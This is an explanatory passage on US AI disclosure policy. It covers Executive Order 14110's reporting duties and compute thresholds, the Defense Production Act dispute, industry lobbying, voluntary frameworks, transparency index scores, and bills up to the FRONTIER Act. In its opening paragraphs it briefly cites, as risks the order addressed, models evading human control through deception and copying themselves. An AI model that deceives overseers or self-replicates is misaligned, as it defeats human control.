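Section 4.2 of the order, in the Federal Register (2023), created separate duties for developers of powerful models and owners of large computing clusters. The first duty applied to developers of dual-use foundation models, which the order defined as having at least tens of billions of parameters and posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

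Companies that were developing such models, or intended to, had to give the government three kinds of information on an ongoing basis:

- their current and planned training, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they protected them from theft
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model fail or cause harm, and what the company had done about the problems found

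NIST was to write guidance for the red-team tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence events, and a model's ability to copy itself. They did not have to run these tests, so a company that had never checked whether its model could help make a biological weapon had no result to report.

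Owners of large computing clusters had to report each cluster's existence, location, and computing power, even if the owners did not develop AI models.

The order set interim thresholds for both duties and let the Commerce Department change them. The threshold for models was 10^26 operations in training, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The lower figure reflected the concern that even a relatively small biological model could help someone design a dangerous organism. The threshold for clusters was a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second in a single data center with fast connections between machines.

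A cluster at that limit would need 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 1,000,000 seconds, or about 11.6 days, to reach the general model threshold at full theoretical speed. Real training runs are slower, and at 40% of full speed the run would take about 29 days. Reaching the biological threshold would take less than 17 minutes at full speed, so a developer could exceed it with a far smaller cluster that its owner did not have to report.

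In *The AI Executive Order*, the law firm Morrison Foerster cited a speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second for Nvidia's H100, then a leading AI chip. Nvidia's figure applies only when the chip skips some calculations involving zeros; otherwise, the chip is half as fast. A cluster would need about 50,500 chips to reach the limit at the higher speed and about 101,000 at the lower one.

### Collecting the reports

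The White House announced on 29 January 2024 that it had used the Defense Production Act to compel developers to report safety test results and other vital information (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order*, 2024). The Commerce Department had issued a mandatory survey only three days earlier, and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said companies would have 30 days to respond, according to Insurance Journal (2024). The White House may therefore not yet have had the results when it made the announcement.

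By October, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce, companies had reported their red-team results, plans to train powerful models, and large computing clusters. The department did not publish the reports. The Defense Production Act generally requires the government to keep such information confidential, so outsiders could not tell how thorough the reports were.

In September 2024, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed replacing the single survey with quarterly reporting. Under the proposal in the Federal Register (2024), a company planning a training run above 10^26 operations in the next six months would notify the bureau by the next quarterly deadline. The bureau would then send detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company with no further activity above the thresholds would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it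 could stop reporting.

The proposal also changed the definition of a cluster. It raised the minimum connection speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, dropped the requirement that the machines be in one data center, and excluded gains from sparsity when measuring capacity. The bureau planned a separate survey for biological models.

The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year in total. With 15 companies, that would be about 333 hours each, or eight weeks for one full-time employee. This is a small burden for a company that can afford a cluster of 100,000 chips. *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024) questioned the computing thresholds. These are easy to apply before training starts, when nobody can test the model yet, but they can miss a dangerous model trained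 efficiently enough to stay below them.

### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act during the Korean War. Its best-known powers, in Title I, let the president make companies fill government orders before others. Biden used the milder information-gathering power in Title VII, as Lawfare explained in 2026. It lets the president require reports and records "necessary or appropriate" to administer the Act, including for studies of whether American industry can support national defense.

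Republican critics argued that the Act did not fit the situation. "There's not a national emergency," Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota told Politico (*Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order*, 2024). At a House hearing in March 2024, a representative from South Carolina made a similar point, adding that AI was not going away, so the new powers had no natural end. The hearing record also cites a letter in which 20 state attorneys general called the reporting system unlawful. According to Fox News, they argued that the Act allowed the government to encourage production but not to regulate how companies develop a technology.

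The Defense Production Act's information-gathering section does not require a war or emergency, so the lack of one is a weak objection to using it. The Act's definition of national defense includes homeland security and protecting critical infrastructure, and the Bureau of Industry and Security had already used the section to survey other industries in peacetime.

The objection about purpose is harder to answer. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the FTC, told the March hearing that the president could order federal agencies to study AI but lacked authority to impose these duties on private companies. Chilson (2024) called section 4.2 a misuse of the Act, and The Washington Times (2024) reported his concern that the government would monitor a whole industry for risks unrelated to production. A permanent duty to report safety tests of a commercial chatbot is less clearly connected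 to defense supply than a survey of how many companies can make a military component.

In its proposed rule, the bureau tried to supply the connection by arguing that makers of military equipment and cybersecurity software would need foundation models, and that the government had to know whether those models were reliable and secure against theft or sabotage. It also wanted to prepare the defense industry for enemies who might use the models to build weapons. This plausibly justifies asking about cyberattacks and stolen weights, but reporting with no end date stretches the idea of an industry study. No court decided the question before Trump revoked the order.

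### Revocation, and how the order compares with the bill

On 23 January 2025, three days after revoking Executive Order 14110, Trump signed another order directing his advisers and federal agencies to review everything the government had done under the revoked order. They were to suspend, revise or rescind actions that conflicted with his policy of strengthening American dominance in AI, or propose doing so. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the January order as part of an effort to reduce regulatory burdens.

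The quarterly reporting rule never took effect. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) still listed it as a proposal in November 2024, and the Commerce Department did not finalize it before the revocation. The department kept its general power, under an earlier executive order, to survey industry, so it could have continued to ask developers for information, but it no longer had an instruction to do so. The new administration later chose voluntary arrangements.

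The bill's requirements would differ from those the order had imposed. Developers had to report only to the government under the order, while the bill would also require them to inform the public. The order covered models still in training, including any that a developer never released. The bill would apply only to developers that provide a model or services based on it, so a company could train a very powerful model for its own use without disclosing anything. The bill also would not require companies to report future training plans or the location of their computing clusters. It would require developers to describe where their training data came from, which the order did not.

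The bill would have a firmer legal basis than the order, because Congress would create the duty directly. The FTC would not have to argue that a commercial chatbot was part of the defense industry. The duty would also be more durable, because the order depended on the president's support and on the Defense Production Act, which Congress must periodically renew. Lawfare noted that the act's latest extension ran only through September 2026.

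The order's advantage was speed. The Commerce Department sent its survey 88 days after Biden signed the order. Trump revoked the order after 448 days, slightly less than the roughly fifteen months that could pass before the 2026 bill required developers to disclose anything.

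## Why the bills stalled: industry opposition, voluntary guidance and the dispute over state laws

Trade groups have fought many AI mandates, but several of the largest accept that companies should document what their AI systems do. They disagree with the bills' sponsors, and with each other, mostly over who would see the documents, which agency would write the rules, and whether states could add their own.

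### What the trade groups wanted

BSA | The Software Alliance represents business software companies such as Microsoft and Salesforce. Its chief executive, Victoria Espinel, told a Senate subcommittee in September 2023 that Congress should require yearly impact assessments for high-risk uses of AI, such as decisions about housing, hiring and credit. Her proposal was similar in scope to the Algorithmic Accountability Act, but companies would have publicly certified compliance instead of sending summary reports to the FTC. The retailer in the earlier example could have certified compliance without revealing the gap between younger and older applicants.

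In April 2026, the AI policy lead at TechNet, which represents technology companies, told Bloomberg Government that the group supports federal transparency rules that build public trust and speed up innovation. TechNet could hold that position and still oppose any particular bill. NetChoice, another technology group, was more hostile to federal mandates. In 2023 it called Executive Order 14110 an "AI red tape wishlist" that would keep new companies out of the market. The order's reporting requirement does little to support that objection, since the Commerce Department expected it to affect at most 15 companies. The objection applies better to the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would cover a software vendor with $8 million in annual receipts. Google and Meta have belonged to both groups, so a group's position may not match what its members would accept.

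The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, set up a commission that concluded in March 2023 that failing to regulate AI would harm the economy. It wanted lawmakers to rely on existing laws where they could and write new ones only to fill gaps. The Chamber had been fighting the FTC since 2021, when it accused the agency of waging war on American business. It later argued that the FTC lacked the authority to write broad rules on data and algorithms. The disclosure bills would have settled that question by giving more power to an agency the Chamber distrusted. That distrust outlasted the Biden administration. Neil Chilson, a former FTC technologist, told Bloomberg Government that companies might welcome a federal standard but still be wary of FTC rulemaking, because critics see the agency as politicized.

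Some companies also argued that mandates were premature. When the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency, asked for comments on AI accountability in 2023, some respondents warned that auditors had no agreed standards. The agency accepted that the standards were immature but still recommended independent audits of high-risk systems. The objection applies less to the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would let companies assess themselves.

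Neither side had an official estimate of what companies would spend on compliance, which makes the cost harder to judge. The Congressional Budget Office normally estimates a bill's costs after a full committee approves it, and no committee approved either of the two main bills.

More than 450 organizations lobbied the federal government on AI in 2023, up from 158 in 2022, according to OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks money in politics. They spent about $957 million on lobbying that year, but the total covers every issue they lobbied on, including taxes and trade. The figures also include groups that wanted stricter rules. The increase came too late to explain why the 2019 and 2022 versions of the Algorithmic Accountability Act failed.

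### The voluntary alternative

Companies that disliked mandates could point to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Congress had ordered the framework, and specified that it be voluntary, in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, part of the defense bill enacted in January 2021.

The framework has four functions. A retailer that followed it for hiring software would first decide who was responsible for the software and add it to a list of the company's AI systems ("govern"). It would then record the software's purpose, its limits and the people it might harm ("map"), test it for problems such as bias and document the methods and results ("measure"), and decide which risks to reduce and record those that remained ("manage"). The resulting records would be much like an impact assessment under the Algorithmic Accountability Act, but the retailer could skip the bias test and would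 not have to send anything to a regulator.

NIST's voluntary framework suited companies because they could adapt it to their own products without risking a fine. It also suited lawmakers who worried about writing technical requirements into a statute that would be hard to change. NIST can revise its guidance without a vote in Congress, and in 2024 it added a supplement on generative AI.

The same flexibility lets a new administration change the guidance for political reasons. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The plan kept the voluntary approach and assigned a NIST center to evaluate advanced models for national security risks, in partnership with developers.

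In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary reviews of new frontier models by federal agencies, as Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The government may learn more about a model from these reviews than from a public system card, since developers can share details with an agency that they would not publish, but developers can decline to take part. In a September letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), 20 organizations, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, complained to Senate leaders that the leading companies' recent commitments would "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" and asked for binding standards and mandatory independent audits.

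### How much developers disclose voluntarily

The best evidence on voluntary disclosure comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities first published in October 2023. They score each developer on 100 yes-or-no indicators covering how it built its main model, the model itself, and how people use it. A developer earns a point for disclosing information, even if it is unflattering. A high score therefore means that outsiders can learn a lot about a model, but it is weak evidence that the model is safe.

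| Edition | Developers scored | Average score out of 100 | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | Researchers searched for public information |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | Same indicators, but developers submitted reports |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40 | Revised indicators; researchers gathered the information where developers did not submit it |

The increase in 2024 was partly due to the new method. Developers could supply information that the researchers might have missed, and some published facts for the first time. The researchers had asked 19 developers to take part, and the 14 that agreed were probably more open than the others.

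The fall in 2025 is also hard to interpret because the researchers added new indicators and scored several companies for the first time, including xAI, which got 14 points. The 18-point drop in the average therefore doesn't mean that a typical developer cut its disclosures by that much.

The differences between companies within one edition are better evidence, because the researchers applied the same indicators to all of them. IBM scored 95 in 2025, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. IBM's score suggests that a company can disclose extensively and stay in business, though IBM sells mainly to other companies and may have more to gain from disclosure than a developer of consumer chatbots. The low scores show that voluntary disclosure leaves large gaps. Developers revealed least about their training data, their computing power and the effects of their models after release. The AI Foundation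 Model Transparency Act would require information on the first two.

### The Thune–Klobuchar bill

Congress came closer to passing a disclosure requirement in 2024 than the fate of the two main bills suggests. In November 2023, Senators John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act with two more senators from each party. The bill would have required companies to report to the Commerce Department before using a "high-impact" AI system and every year afterward (Congressional Record, 2023).

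A high-impact system was one built specifically to make decisions affecting access to housing, employment, credit, education, health care or insurance, in a way that posed a significant risk to constitutional rights or safety. The reports would have covered the system's purpose, input data and pre-deployment tests. They would have included performance measures and known limitations only "if available."

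This was much narrower than the Algorithmic Accountability Act. A retailer that bought software designed to reject job applicants might have had to report, but one that asked a general-purpose chatbot to rank résumés might not have, because the chatbot's developer had not built it for hiring. The bill also defined significant risk as a combination of severe, high-intensity, high-probability and long-duration harm, and a company could easily have concluded that its software did not meet that definition.

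The Thune–Klobuchar bill would have required a company to update its report after a material change to a system's purpose or to the type of data it used, so a routine software update would not have triggered a new one. The Algorithmic Accountability Act leaves that question open. The Thune–Klobuchar bill also had stricter requirements for "critical-impact" systems, including some used in criminal justice, which the later versions of the Algorithmic Accountability Act leave out.

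The Senate Commerce Committee approved an amended version on 31 July 2024, but the full Senate never voted on it, and it lapsed when that Congress ended five months later. The short time left is one plausible reason, but it cannot explain the later delay. Thune became majority leader in January 2025, which gave him control of the Senate's calendar, yet he and Klobuchar were still working on an unreleased successor in September 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

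Congress has been more willing to require documentation from the government itself. The Advancing American AI Act, which it passed as part of the defense bill in December 2022, requires federal agencies to keep inventories of their AI uses and publish them as far as practicable. Trump had already ordered such inventories in 2020, so the law made an existing practice more durable. It avoided two of the main reasons for opposition because it imposed no reporting duty on private companies and did not affect state laws.

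The inventories also show that a legal duty does not guarantee good records. In December 2023, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found incomplete or inaccurate entries in 15 of the 20 inventories it examined.

### The moratorium and the states

By 2025, many technology companies were more worried about state laws than federal ones. States adopted more than 100 AI laws in the first half of that year, according to National Conference of State Legislatures figures cited by Built In. Many of these laws had little to do with disclosure by developers, but companies argued that complying with different rules in every state would be costly. Congress could preempt, or override, the state rules with or without setting a national standard.

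In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing many state AI laws. LawAI, a legal research organization, described the moratorium as replacing those laws "with essentially nothing." Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, tried to save it by tying it to federal broadband money and then by negotiating a five-year version, but the deal collapsed. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it.

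The vote makes opposition to preemption look stronger than it was. Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium once the deal had failed, and other senators who disliked it could still support preemption as part of a federal standard. Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defense bill later in 2025 but dropped the idea in December.

California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, release a transparency report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. New York and Illinois followed with similar legislation.

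*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found that modest state proposals reflecting existing industry practice became law, while the most demanding ones failed. That makes it harder to blame the federal bills' failure on resistance to disclosure itself. A state legislature can pass a disclosure law without deciding what happens to other states' laws, but Congress has had difficulty avoiding that question.

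Trump tried to weaken the state laws without waiting for Congress. In December 2025 he signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court. He also directed the chair of the Federal Communications Commission to begin a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. The commission's authority over AI developers is doubtful because Congress created it to regulate communications. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national framework that would override state laws.

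### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft that combined federal duties for AI developers with preemption of state laws. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. It would also have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, though they could still have regulated how people use them.

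Many groups disliked the bargain. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" in Roll Call, and his organization ran advertisements against it in Trahan's home state. *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, in the Washington Examiner, also reported opposition from industry and labor groups. LawAI thought Congress should reject the draft, but it said a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step."

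The sponsors made changes in roughly that direction. On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, with three sponsors from each party. It would apply to companies that had trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three levels of duties. Each level includes the duties of the levels above it in this table.

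| Developer | Financial test, over the previous 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | None | Publish a transparency report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish a risk framework; register with the Commerce Department; undergo a yearly independent audit |
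| Very large frontier | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Give a licensed outside organization continuing access to assess its safeguards |

A startup with $100 million in revenue that had spent $2 billion on AI would have avoided the main duties in the June draft but would count as a large developer under this bill. *Congress moves at tech pace* supports this change because some laboratories spend heavily long before they have much to sell. It also notes that developers would have 72 hours to report an incident, down from 15 days in the draft.

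Unlike the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, the bill would let developers redact trade secrets from their transparency reports. Independent assessors of the very large developers would see the unredacted material and could check whether a redaction hid a serious problem. Smaller developers' redactions would not be checked this way. Putting a new Commerce Department official in charge would also avoid the dispute over FTC rulemaking, though penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day.

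The FRONTIER Act would go well beyond disclosure by letting the commerce secretary suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The first order could last up to 45 days. This power would let the government act on information in the reports, but a lawmaker who would accept publication of test results might still oppose it.

The sponsors narrowed the preemption clause to cover only state rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. The June draft would have displaced California's law on training-data summaries, but the July text probably would not, because that law does not concern catastrophic risk. The narrower clause won over Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. But it has no expiration date, and Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that a state discovering a new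 catastrophic risk in 2035 would have to wait for Congress to update the federal rules.

Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, preferred uniform safety standards to a "fifty-state patchwork." Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the FRONTIER Act imperfect but said Congress needed something that could become law (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill went to two House committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no later action as of September.

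### Party leaders and the next Congress

AI companies' warnings about their own models increased the pressure on Congress in September 2026. Trahan and Don Beyer led members of both parties in urging House leaders to act immediately (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). On 24 September, Coons, Britt, Schatz and Lankford announced a transparency bill that would rely on the FTC, so the House and Senate now had bipartisan proposals that favored different agencies.

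Speaker Mike Johnson saw no need for legislation. He told reporters that AI companies "can self-police, they can self-regulate," and warned that a moratorium on AI development would cost the United States its lead over China. None of the disclosure bills would impose a general moratorium, so his warning was a weak argument against them. Trump called the danger a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. His tone later softened, and Reuters reported in November that he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the country far behind China.

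Republican leaders in the Senate were more open to a bill but doubtful about its chances. Thune called his work with Klobuchar the "right approach" but wondered whether it would get any traction. Cruz, who was also working on that bill, said his committee might hold a markup if the parties could agree. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, was not part of the negotiations. She wanted strong federal standards with independent testing, and opposed preempting state laws if the federal standard was too weak. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, thought an AI bill would be "impossible" before the midterm elections and probably in the session after them (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*).

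Democrats were also split between those who wanted to compromise with Republicans and those who wanted sweeping regulation, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). In September, House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries nevertheless cited Trahan's work as an example of what the party was doing on AI.

On 19 November, after Democrats won both chambers, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and promised the full text later (Targeted News Service). In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, an opinion article of 1 December, Trahan (2026) argued that voters had backed guardrails and that the party could not wait until 2028 to deliver them.

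When the new Congress begins in January 2027, Johnson and Thune will lose control of the calendar and Cruz will lose his committee chair, which Cantwell is in line to take. Disclosure bills should then get hearings and markups more easily. Preemption may become harder to negotiate, since Democrats will have less reason to trade state laws for a modest federal standard, while Trump and much of the industry still want those laws replaced. If Trump vetoed a bill, Senate Democrats would need 11 Republican votes to override the veto.
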